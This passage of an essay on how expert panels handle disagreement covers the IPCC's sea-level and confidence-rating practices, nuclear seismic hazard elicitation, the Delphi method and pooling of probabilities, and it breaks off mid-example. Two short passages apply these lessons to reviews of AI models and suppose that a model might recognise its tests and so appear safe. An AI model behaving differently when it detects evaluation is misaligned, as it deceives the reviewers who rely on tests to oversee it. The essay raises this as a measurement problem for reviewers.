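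Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and several colleagues replied in a letter to *Science*. According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they accused the critics of "several misleading statements". They pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered that people often ignore such warnings, and that the figure of 59 centimetres was already circulating without them. Solomon's group was right that the summary included the warning, but the critics have the stronger argument, because a panel that writes for busy people should expect them to copy the table without the warning.

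It's less clear that the search for consensus was to blame. For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed scientists and studied IPCC documents to find out why the Fourth Assessment contained no projection for West Antarctica. They concluded that the new data were the main reason, but that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. According to extracts reprinted in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), none of their interviewees on the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

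They also found that other author teams in the same assessment had handled disagreement differently. The team that estimated how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles showed the full spread of plausible answers. A separate working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and rated its confidence in that range. All these teams worked under the same consensus rules, so the rules can't fully explain why the sea-level authors left the ice out.

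Brysse and colleagues propose a broader explanation, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and they risk their reputations more by predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than by missing one that does. In 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic. A mild late winter prevented it, newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would wait for "a complete story" before its next press release. Brysse and colleagues suspect the bias is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone.

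Their best evidence is that the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, when the Third Assessment had predicted less than two. But their evidence comes from a small number of cases. Several of the reviews they cite use overlapping data, and one found that the IPCC's First Assessment had overpredicted both warming and sea-level rise. The three critiques also aren't independent, because Oppenheimer helped write all of them. The bias is plausible, and the sea-level case fits it well, but the evidence doesn't show that expert panels in general understate risk.

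### What agreed wording is good for

The traditional argument for agreed wording is that agreement gives scientists authority. If experts reach different conclusions from the same evidence, people may think some of them are careless or biased. Oppenheimer and colleagues accept that the IPCC's early findings helped bring about the UN climate treaty and the Kyoto Protocol. Hulme replies that courts and parliaments have authority without unanimity, and that people might trust the IPCC more if they could see that it had treated minority views fairly.

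*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe et al., 2019) partly supports both sides. Howe and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more if the prediction included a best case and a worst case as well as the most likely outcome. The benefit disappeared if the scientists also admitted that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict. Admitting uncertainty therefore needn't reduce trust in a panel, but a range seems to work better than an open-ended warning like the one in the Fourth Assessment.

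Agreed wording may also protect a panel from capture, meaning control by someone with an interest in its conclusions. Every government can object to a sentence, so none can easily insert one that suits only itself. Governments also find it awkward to attack a summary they have approved. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming and would only "note" it. They had allowed the report's summary to be approved two months earlier, and they disputed the verb but largely did not challenge the findings.

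The same power to object makes it easy to remove material. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the Fifth Assessment's chapter on international cooperation, wrote an open letter to the organisers about the April 2014 approval meeting. He said delegates approved his part of the summary only after deleting almost 75% of the text, to remove whatever made any government uncomfortable. The material stayed in the full chapter, which far fewer people read. Line-by-line approval seems to protect a summary much better against false additions than against politically convenient omissions.

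### How to spot a dispute behind agreed wording

A summary may omit an important quantity. The quickest check is to compare it with the previous edition, as Oppenheimer and colleagues did when they noticed that West Antarctica had been left out. There may be a legitimate reason for the omission, such as the failure of the old models, but the authors can then explain this beside the numbers and list other researchers' estimates.

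A range may also exclude credible published results. The Fourth Assessment couldn't have cited the estimates of up to two metres of sea-level rise, which appeared soon afterwards. A panel may also have good reasons to reject a high estimate, but someone who reads only the summary should be able to learn that the estimate exists, as readers could in 2021.

The hardest sign to notice is a phrase that each side reads differently. "Several tenths of a meter" could mean 0.3 metres to one author and 0.8 to another, and a flood barrier built for 0.3 may fail at 0.8. A chair can test such a phrase by asking each member to write down privately what number it stands for. If the answers are close, the panel can print the number; otherwise, the members have agreed only on the wording.

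Reviewers could easily agree that an AI model "showed no serious misbehaviour in testing". One may mean that the model is probably safe, and another only that the tests found nothing, perhaps because the model recognised them. An estimated misbehaviour rate that assumes the model never recognises a test would have the same flaw as the 2007 sea-level range. The reviewers could instead follow the 2021 example and print two estimates, one that assumes the tests are representative and one that allows for the model having recognised many of them.

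## Rating confidence in a finding

The IPCC attaches ratings to its main conclusions to show readers how well each one is supported. Readers can't judge this from a range of numbers alone, because one panel may base the range on forty years of measurements while another gets the same range from a single model that nobody has checked.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) is a short set of instructions that IPCC authors follow. It contains one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome in words that each stand for a range of numbers. The IPCC kept the same note for the Sixth Assessment.

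### How authors rate a finding

Chapter authors should each write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the group discusses it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the numbers in the previous report.

The authors then judge the evidence by its type (measurements, theory, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. They rate it "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Five papers that all use data from one satellite are not independent lines, because a fault in the satellite would affect all five.

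Next they judge agreement across the scientific field, not just among the people writing the chapter, as "low", "medium" or "high". Agreement also differs from consistency, because three poor studies can all give the same answer without convincing many scientists.

The authors combine their judgements of evidence and agreement into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should both raise the rating, but the note gives no exact conversion. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors should report those two terms without a confidence rating. They should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, such as the ice-sheet collapse in the Sixth Assessment's higher sea-level projection, and explain why they are including them.

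Authors add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability, for example with statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. The terms mean:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
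| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The boundaries between likelihood terms are meant to be fuzzy, and authors who can give a more precise probability should do so. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

Authors should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give it a likelihood, and they may then leave out the confidence rating. A "likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore usually implies high confidence, though a reader who hasn't seen the guidance wouldn't know this. The authors must also explain in the chapter how they judged the evidence and agreement, so that others can check the rating.

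### Why a likely outcome can have low confidence

Confidence describes how strong the grounds for a probability are, so it can be high even when the probability is low. For example, someone throwing a fair pair of dice can have very high confidence that a double six is extremely unlikely, because its probability is 1 in 36.

Suppose the reactor committee receives two findings about the weld. The first is that the weld will likely last another 20 years. This is rated low confidence because the 70% chance comes from the only model of this type of steel, and nobody has tested the model. The second is that the weld is unlikely to last another 40 years. This is rated high confidence because engineers have followed hundreds of similar welds and only a fifth lasted that long. The committee should pay for better evidence before it relies on the 20-year forecast, but it can already start planning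 to replace the weld within 40 years.

Confidence also suggests how far a probability might move when new evidence arrives. If two out of three pumps survive a test, a simple estimate of the survival rate is 66.7%, the same as if 200 out of 300 survive. If the next pump fails, the estimate falls to 50% in the small test but only to 66.4% in the large one.

"Likely, low confidence" is therefore meaningful but easy to misread, since many people will remember only the word "likely". The IPCC has good reason to discourage it. Authors who give a likelihood without high confidence must at least print the lower confidence rating beside it.

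### Two assessments of climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. Scientists can't measure it directly, so they estimate it from warming since the nineteenth century, from ancient climates such as ice ages, and from physical understanding and computer models.

In 2013 the Fifth Assessment concluded that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence. A reader can roughly reconstruct this rating from the guidance. There was a lot of evidence of several types, and most of it was compatible with a value in that range. Most researchers accepted the range too, so high confidence was reasonable. Many of the studies also gave probabilities, which let the authors judge that there was at least a 66% chance that the true value was in the range, and so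 call it "likely".

The previous assessment had given a best estimate of 3°C, but the Fifth Assessment Report gave none. A footnote in its summary explained that the lines of evidence did not agree on a value. Several studies of recent warming pointed to about 2°C, while the average climate model gave more than 3°C. The same research thus led to high agreement on the range and low agreement on the best number within it.

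The Sixth Assessment gave a best estimate again in 2021, along with a much narrower range.

| | Fifth Assessment (2013) | Sixth Assessment (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | None | 3°C |
| Likely range | 1.5–4.5°C (high confidence) | 2.5–4°C (high confidence) |
| Low values | Extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence) | Very likely range starts at 2°C (high confidence) |
| High values | Very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence) | Very likely range ends at 5°C (medium confidence) |

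Most importantly, scientists had found a good explanation for the low estimates. In recent decades, parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed less than other waters. This pattern favours low clouds, which reflect sunlight and slow the warming. As those waters catch up, the clouds will probably reflect less, so the warming so far makes the climate look less sensitive than it is. Researchers had also learned much more about how clouds respond to warming and had better reconstructions of ancient climates.

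Once the disagreement was largely explained, the authors could combine the lines of evidence instead of just comparing them. Suppose three methods each estimate climate sensitivity with a typical error of 1°C. If the errors are independent, the average of the three estimates has a typical error of about 0.58°C (1 divided by the square root of 3). Averaging won't remove an error that all three methods share, and if one method is biased, as the studies of recent warming seem to have been, the average will be biased too.

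Averaging the estimates in 2013 would probably have given a figure fairly close to 3°C, but the authors would have had no good explanation for why estimates from the recent record were lower. By reporting the disagreement, they showed other researchers what needed explaining.

### What the public makes of the words

Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how the public interprets the IPCC's likelihood terms, using 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. People read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance of a different outcome, when the IPCC means 10% at most.

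The researchers also tested a simple remedy, printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)". People then gave answers closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended that it state the likelihood scale in numbers as well as words. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the panel promised to highlight the definitions more often and encouraged authors to give more precise probabilities where they could. Many readers still have to remember what the words mean or look them up in a table.

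Even specialists can get the ranges wrong. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) recommends printing the numerical range alongside each likelihood term, but its example, "very likely (66–100%)", gives the range for "likely".

### How IPCC authors use the scales

Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports in 2018. The researchers showed them combinations such as "likely" with "medium confidence" and asked what range of probabilities each meant. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the official range.

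| Combination | Answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These results are poor for people who write the reports, but they probably exaggerate how confused those people are. An author who reads "likely" as 60 to 90% counts as wrong, even though the guidance calls the boundaries fuzzy. Authors also gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, for findings with medium confidence. That breaks the official rule that a confidence rating doesn't change the meaning of "likely", but it is a sensible way to treat a probability with weaker support.

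Among the authors surveyed, 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. The 81% figure is rough because only 16 physical scientists answered. One participant asked how anyone could put a likelihood on whether mainstream economics is right.

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, counted the ratings in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people who had worked on two of them. One chapter of the report on 1.5°C of warming contained 71% of the report's likelihood terms. The same chapter had 42% of the report's authors with a background in the IPCC's physical science group, which has always used these terms most. The chapter's subject may partly explain why it used so many, but habit probably does too.

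The interviewees disagreed about what the scales mean. Most derived confidence more or less mechanically from evidence and agreement, so that "limited evidence, high agreement" becomes "medium confidence". Two thought a confidence rating added something, because authors then take personal responsibility for the judgement. One author said "very confident" and "very likely" were practically the same, while others thought a likelihood only described a model's output and someone still had to judge the model.

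A change in the scales may have added to this confusion. The Fourth Assessment defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 guidance kept the confidence terms but stopped assigning probabilities to them.

Some of the inconsistency has more ordinary causes. Authors write these reports on top of their normal jobs, and some leave the ratings until the text is nearly finished. One author told Janzwood that it was hard to avoid writing "likely" in its everyday sense.

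Low ratings are fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but almost disappear from each report's Summary for Policymakers. Authors explained that space was short and that governments might ask why they were being told about something so uncertain. This is understandable, but someone who reads only the summary will think scientists are surer about the whole subject than they are. The practice may also lead authors to leave out poorly understood dangers that a government should prepare for.

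### One rating for two different problems

The most serious objection to the confidence scale is that it does not distinguish weak evidence from disagreement between experts. "Medium confidence" can describe an undisputed finding that rests on a few small studies, or a finding with a large body of good research that two groups of experts interpret in opposite ways.

More studies can strengthen weak evidence, but when experts interpret the same studies differently, resolving the disagreement takes a test of the method, as in the dispute over the weld, or an explanation like the one that reconciled the estimates of climate sensitivity. A government that sees only "medium confidence" can't tell whether to pay for more studies or for work to resolve a disagreement.

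Some IPCC authors share this worry. One author surveyed by Kause and colleagues reported evidence and agreement separately because they did not believe the two could be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Others seem to notice the problem when the two judgements conflict. When a finding was described as having robust evidence but low agreement, 14% of authors declined to give a confidence rating, compared with 3% when both were high. Those who did give ratings put somewhat more weight on evidence than on agreement, so a serious dispute may lower a rating less than readers would expect.

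Mach and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in 2017. As Janzwood describes it, the IPCC would abolish the confidence scale and turn the judgements of evidence and agreement into five levels of "scientific understanding". Authors would have one fewer scale to confuse, but whether this answers the objection depends on how the levels are defined. If they only run from poor to good understanding, they will mix the two problems just as confidence does, so the IPCC would have to reserve at least one level for conflicting evidence.

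Mach and colleagues would also prefer authors to give only a likelihood where they have one. This would make sentences easier to read, but a likelihood alone can't show how much research supports a finding. For example, the First, Second, Third and Fifth Assessments all gave 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, although the research behind that range grew enormously between 1990 and 2013.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill examined a different problem, the question of how confidence and likelihood fit together. The Fifth Assessment reported medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed 6°C, meaning a chance of at most 10%. It also reported high confidence that there was at least a 66% chance of a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves at most 34% for all other values, including those above 6°C. This makes it unclear whether the confidence rating for values above 6°C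 is medium or high.

They solve this by attaching the confidence to the probability rather than the outcome. The authors can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most about a third. The wider claim is easier to support, so it deserves more confidence. Formally, each confidence level has a set of probability distributions that the authors consider possible, and the set for high confidence contains the set for medium confidence. A decision-maker can choose a set according to how bad a mistake would be.

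Kause and colleagues see their survey as evidence against this idea, because the scientists gave wider ranges when confidence was lower. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a scientist who widens the range of a precise, medium-confidence claim to be safer is making the same trade between precision and confidence. The proposal would make the ratings more logical, but authors would still have to merge evidence and agreement to produce them.

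There is a reasonable case for keeping the scheme as it is. Physicists and economists can both use it, and most of Janzwood's interviewees thought it worked fairly well. The IPCC kept it unchanged for the Sixth Assessment partly so that readers could compare ratings with those in the Fifth. A minister with ten minutes to read a summary may find one rating more useful than two.

IPCC authors already have to judge evidence and agreement separately and explain both in the chapter, but that explanation doesn't help people who read only the summary. In the three special reports, terms for evidence and agreement made up 0%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the ratings in the summaries, although the InterAcademy Council had recommended in 2010 that every summary use them. The IPCC's rules are therefore better than its practice, and it could fix much of the problem without a new scale.

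### Guidance for the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC was still using the 2010 guidance early in the Seventh Assessment. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which the organisers of a workshop that February prepared, cites that guidance as the basis for confidence ratings. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper, but its chair, Jim Skea, was one of the organisers.

The paper also describes GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, as a possible addition. Reviewers using GRADE typically check for five weaknesses: biased studies, conflicting results, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, imprecise estimates, and studies missing because nobody published them. This would help with mixed ratings, because a reader could see whether the problem was conflicting results or something else.

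In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues propose an updated procedure for evidence about whether climate policies work. They argue that confidence ratings often depend on expert judgement that others could not replicate, and propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and assess studies by rules set in advance. Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 note, is a co-author.

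The IPCC has time to consider such changes. In December 2026, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on when the main reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### Separate the two judgements before merging them

In both its summary and its full report, any panel that rates its findings should report evidence and agreement separately before merging them into one rating. If agreement is low, the panel should add a sentence saying what the experts disagree about.

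For the ageing reactor, a rating of "medium confidence that the weld will hold" is not much help to an inspector unless the committee explains it. The committee could add, "The evidence is robust because there are many good laboratory samples, but agreement is low because members disagree about whether the samples show how steel ages in a working reactor." The inspector would then know to ask for a test of the laboratory method instead of more samples.

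## Asking experts for probabilities

IPCC authors may base a likelihood on expert elicitation. The nuclear industry relies on this method because it needs probabilities for events that hardly appear in the record. A reactor in the eastern United States may have to withstand shaking that occurs there once in 100,000 years, but researchers' earthquake data for the region begin in 1568.

### Two studies of the same reactors

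In the 1980s, two groups used experts to estimate how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the NRC. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, did the other for a group of plant owners.

Both studies needed a model of where and how often earthquakes happen, and a ground-motion model, which predicts how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. Together, the two models give the chance per year that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength.

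According to the NRC's 2012 history of such studies, the groups treated their experts differently. Livermore had one panel for earthquake sources and another for ground motion. It sent the experts questionnaires and helped them individually, but did not hold workshops or encourage them to discuss their answers with each other. EPRI formed teams that each had a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave all the teams the same data and held workshops. EPRI's own staff handled ground motion.

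The studies had 56 sites in common. Livermore's average estimates were systematically higher for shaking with an annual chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which usually contributes most to a plant's earthquake risk. But the median estimates generally agreed, according to *Imperfect science* (1997). A few very high estimates can raise an average a lot while barely moving the median, so this pattern suggested that such estimates had raised Livermore's averages.

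One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had given answers far outside the range of the other four, which greatly affected the average. Suppose four experts' models imply damaging shaking once in 100,000 years, and the fifth expert's model implies once in 1,000. The average rate is then about once in 4,800 years, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. The median is still once in 100,000 years.

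Another cause was more technical. Seismologists usually describe how often earthquakes occur with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude M. The value of a sets the overall number of earthquakes, and b sets how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. The two values need to match. If a region has one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years, then a = 3.4 fits with b = 1.1, and a = 2.6 fits with b = 0.9. These pairs predict an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more about once in 1,600 years and once in 630 years.

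An analyst who treats a and b as unrelated can pair a = 3.4 with b = 0.9. This pair predicts one magnitude 6 earthquake a century, and six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the region has had. Averaging all four combinations gives a rate of magnitude 6 earthquakes nearly three times the average for the two matching pairs. The NRC and the Department of Energy found that an important reason for the gap between the studies was that the Livermore experts' answers did not link a and b.

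### How the dispute ended

In 1993, Livermore changed how it combined its ground-motion experts' views, which greatly reduced the outlier's influence. The NRC published the updated Livermore results the next year, but the two estimates still differed. The NRC had already begun a programme in 1991 to make sure that existing plants had enough safety margin to cope with the revised estimates. This was a sensible way to limit the dispute's effects, because the NRC didn't have to wait for the experts to agree about a plant that was strong enough under either estimate.

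The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI also set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Some of the sponsors wanted its seven members to resolve the differences between the studies, but the committee decided it would be more useful to recommend a better method for future studies. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues concluded that such studies often differ more because of how their authors gather and combine judgements than because of the earth science.

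That is plausible, but the committee did not prove it. It chose not to search the two studies for errors and acknowledged that nobody had fully explained the gap. DOE (1992), a Department of Energy standard, notes that the studies also used very different numbers of ground-motion models and weighted them very differently. These differences are partly procedural, since Livermore's panel produced a wider range of opinions, but someone still had to judge which models were good.

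Newer work eventually replaced both studies. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and those in the central and eastern states used a new regional model of earthquake sources, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*.

### The seismic committee's procedure

The committee's most useful idea was to separate the experts' jobs. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it against criticism. An evaluator impartially examines everybody's models and data, including their own. An integrator then builds a combined model that shows how much is uncertain. The same people normally evaluate and integrate, but proponents have no say in how much weight their models get.

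An evaluator may briefly act as a proponent if everyone present knows about the switch. According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), some scientists who did this pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and a few proposed dropping those models. The head of a team must remove any member who keeps taking sides.

The guidelines describe four levels of study.

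| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team, sometimes more than one | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Two or more |
| 3 | Larger teams, each of which agrees on one model | At least three workshops | Ideally five |
| 4 | Separate experts or small groups, whose models a facilitator combines | At least three workshops | Four to seven |

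Cost and effort rise most between Level 2 and Level 3. The NRC has equal confidence in Levels 3 and 4, and most nuclear studies now use Level 3 because it is easier to run.

The first workshop at these higher levels covers the data. The organisers show which questions affect the hazard most, and scientists who collected the relevant data explain its limits. They are supposed to save their interpretations for the second workshop, where proponents of competing models debate each other and take questions from the evaluators.

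The teams then build preliminary models, and an analyst uses them to calculate the hazard at the site. At the third workshop, the teams see which of their assumptions affect the result most and defend their choices. If two models of a fault give almost the same hazard, the team can stop arguing about them. After the workshop, the teams revise their models and the analyst runs the final calculations.

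Independent reviewers follow the study from the start, a process the guidelines call participatory peer review. They check the plan, comment in writing after each workshop and can question the teams directly at the third. If they only saw the finished report, a serious omission could force the teams to redo almost everything. They judge whether the teams have considered the full range of models and justified their choices, even if the reviewers would have chosen differently.

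The reviewers have less room to disagree. In 2012 the NRC advised making every effort to avoid a "minority view" among them, and the current guidance also expects their chair to get them to a common position. A regulator might want to know that one reviewer in five thought the teams had missed something, even though a plant owner will find a single verdict convenient.

### Representing the range of defensible views

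A study should represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", in the words of the guidelines. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest value that someone could defend with evidence.

This differs from averaging opinions. Suppose the reactor committee has ten members who must predict how much the crack in the weld will grow in ten years. Seven rely on laboratory samples and predict 6 millimetres, and three rely on the operating record and predict 1 millimetre. The average is 4.5 millimetres, which none of them believes. It would fall to 2.5 if the chair had invited three members who rely on the samples and seven who rely on the record.

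Evaluators would instead ask how well each method has predicted cracks in the past. They might give 60% of the weight to the operating record, 30% to the samples, and 10% to a third method that nobody on the committee uses, which predicts 3 millimetres. Their report would show all three possibilities with their weights, usually in a branching diagram called a logic tree. The weights depend on the evidence for each method, not on how many committee members support it.

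The aim also differs from ordinary consensus. The members of a Level 3 team have to agree that their distribution fairly represents what is known, but they don't have to agree on how much the crack will grow. Budnitz and colleagues thought experts were unlikely to agree on a single correct interpretation of a complex question in earth science. People who disagree about the answer can often still agree that a distribution is fair.

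The committee originally described the aim as representing the views that the "informed technical community" would hold if it had done the study itself. Some readers took this to mean a poll of scientists, so the NRC changed the wording to "technically defensible interpretations" in 2012.

Level 4 comes closer to averaging, because the facilitator often gives each expert's model equal weight. But by then each expert is supposed to have represented the whole field's uncertainty, not just a favourite theory, so an outlier should distort the average less than in the Livermore study.

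The first of two good objections to this approach is that somebody has to decide which models are defensible. Under the guidelines, teams should leave out models they consider indefensible rather than include them with a tiny weight for completeness. This keeps out bad models, but it could also keep out an unpopular one that turns out to be right. The teams must explain each exclusion in writing, which at least lets an outsider challenge it.

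The second is that nobody can check whether a study has succeeded. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can show that a team has captured the right range, so confidence must come from the procedure and the reviewers. A team could follow every step and still be wrong if the whole field shares a mistake. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* chapter on the committee's report praised the report's "substantial contributions" but noted that it dealt mainly with how to obtain and combine expert opinion, and much less with how to calculate the hazard.

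### How to interview an expert

Even when a panel holds workshops, someone has to turn each expert's knowledge into numbers. NRC guidance from 1996 lists nine parts of an acceptable elicitation, from defining the objectives to documenting the results.

The interviewer first needs an exact question. "Is the weld likely to fail?" is too vague, because one expert may be thinking of a small leak this year and another of a burst pipe at any time before the plant closes. A better question is "By how many millimetres will this crack deepen in the next ten years, if the reactor runs at its present power and nobody repairs the weld?" A good test is whether someone who could see the future could answer the question without asking what it means.

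The expert then practises on questions with known answers, which shows her how often the truth falls outside her ranges. Next, she goes through the evidence for fast growth and for slow growth, including studies she dislikes. If she recalls only evidence for the view she already holds, her range will probably be too narrow.

The interviewer asks for the extremes before the middle, because experts who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they choose their limits. The expert might say there is a 5% chance that the crack will deepen by less than 0.5 millimetres and a 5% chance that it will deepen by more than 6. The interviewer can challenge the upper limit by asking her to imagine that the crack has deepened by 9 millimetres and explain how. If she can easily think of a reason, such as a change in the water chemistry, she may want to raise that limit. She gives her median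 last, the value that she thinks the truth is as likely to be above as below.

She also explains her reasons, and the interviewer writes them down so that others can check them. Finally, she sees the consequences of her numbers. If, by her estimates, one similar weld in five should already have failed, and none has, she can revise her answers.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a cheaper alternative, the Delphi method, in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who gave which answers. An organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and they may revise their own. The process usually takes a few rounds.

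Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, and nobody has to travel. But the answers can converge for bad reasons. An expert who sees that her estimate is ten times everyone else's may move towards the group because she has learned something or is tired of explaining herself. The organiser can't easily tell which, so the narrower range can look like better knowledge when it isn't.

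In Livermore's study, as in the first round of a Delphi exercise, the experts filled in questionnaires separately and the report did not attach names to their answers. The seismic committee found that experts who never met could disagree by accident because they had made different assumptions. A face-to-face argument can reveal this in minutes, but it also gives confident speakers more influence. A reasonable compromise is for experts to write down their estimates privately, discuss them in person and then revise them privately.

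### What goes wrong

The most common problem is overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer should have fallen outside 2% of the ranges, but it fell outside more than a third of them. After the students saw how badly they had done, it still fell outside about a fifth of their ranges.

These were students answering general questions, and specialists may do better in their own field. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the guidelines' claim that the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of their biases and encourage them to resist them. The guidelines describe their own account as simplified and probably behind the latest research. Asking experts to explain how an extreme value could happen seems more promising than a general warning. Test questions, which the Antarctic ice-sheet study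 used, can show which experts are still overconfident.

Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has already seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described spinning a wheel in front of people and asking them what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant.

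Experts are much more likely to anchor on a previous estimate for the same reactor than on a number from a wheel. The guidelines therefore suggest hiding the calculated strength of the shaking in early results and showing only how much each assumption changes it. They also advise teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people become attached to work that took them weeks.

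Vague questions, like vague wording in a report, can hide disagreement. If two experts both give a 10% chance of "failure" but one means a leak and the other a burst pipe, nobody will notice the difference unless they explain their reasons.

Experts may also answer strategically to get the result they want. If four of five experts put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000, the fifth can raise the average to 1 in 10,000 by answering about 1 in 2,200. Strategic answering is hard to measure because a strategic answer can look just like an honest but unusual one, and an expert with an extreme view, such as Livermore's outlier, may well be sincere. Asking everyone for evidence is better than guessing at their motives, since an extreme estimate without good support deserves little weight whether or not it is sincere.

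### When elicitation is worth the trouble

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), Granger Morgan warned against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. He argued that it should build on the best available evidence, and that people should use it only when that evidence will still be too weak for a decision that has to be made soon. He also pointed out that some topics have no experts whose knowledge gives them a basis for predictions. Asking twenty people instead of one doesn't help in that case, although the results may look more scientific.

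The reactor committee should therefore not hold an elicitation about the crack if an inspector could measure it next month. An elicitation makes more sense if the plant needs a decision now and no one can measure the crack for two years.

A full study is slow and expensive. A study of the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, used ten experts and took about two and a half years, according to the NRC. Later studies of other questions about the site were narrower, used only four or five experts, and took about a year each.

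According to the NRC guidelines, each team member in a Level 3 earthquake study typically attends three workshops and at least four working meetings, most of which last three days or more. By this rough estimate, two teams of five would spend at least 210 person-days in meetings alone. The project also has to pay for reviewers, outside experts, the work between meetings and a manager who spends at least half of each week on it. This may be worth it for a reactor that will run for sixty years, especially since the results should stay valid for some time.

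The full procedure would make little sense for an AI model that the developer may replace within months. In a day or two, a reviewer could use its quickest parts: writing a precise question, collecting private estimates with reasons, and letting people revise them after debating them. The full procedure would better suit a question that many reviews share, such as how often models recognise tests, but the organisers should first check whether an experiment could answer the question.

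## Combining experts' probabilities and scoring the experts

An elicitation gives a panel one probability from each expert, but a regulator usually wants a single number. Statisticians call combining the probabilities "pooling". Several pooling methods are reasonable, and when experts disagree a lot, the choice of method can determine the result.

### Three experts, one weld and three pooled answers

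Suppose three experts estimate the chance that the weld in the ageing reactor will fail in a given year. One says 1 in 1,000,000, another says 1 in 100,000 and the most worried says 1 in 100. The panel could take the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average:

(0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0033

It could also multiply the three numbers together and take the cube root, which gives the geometric mean:

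(0.000001 × 0.00001 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.000046

Or it could take the median, the middle answer, which is 0.00001. The two means differ about 72-fold.

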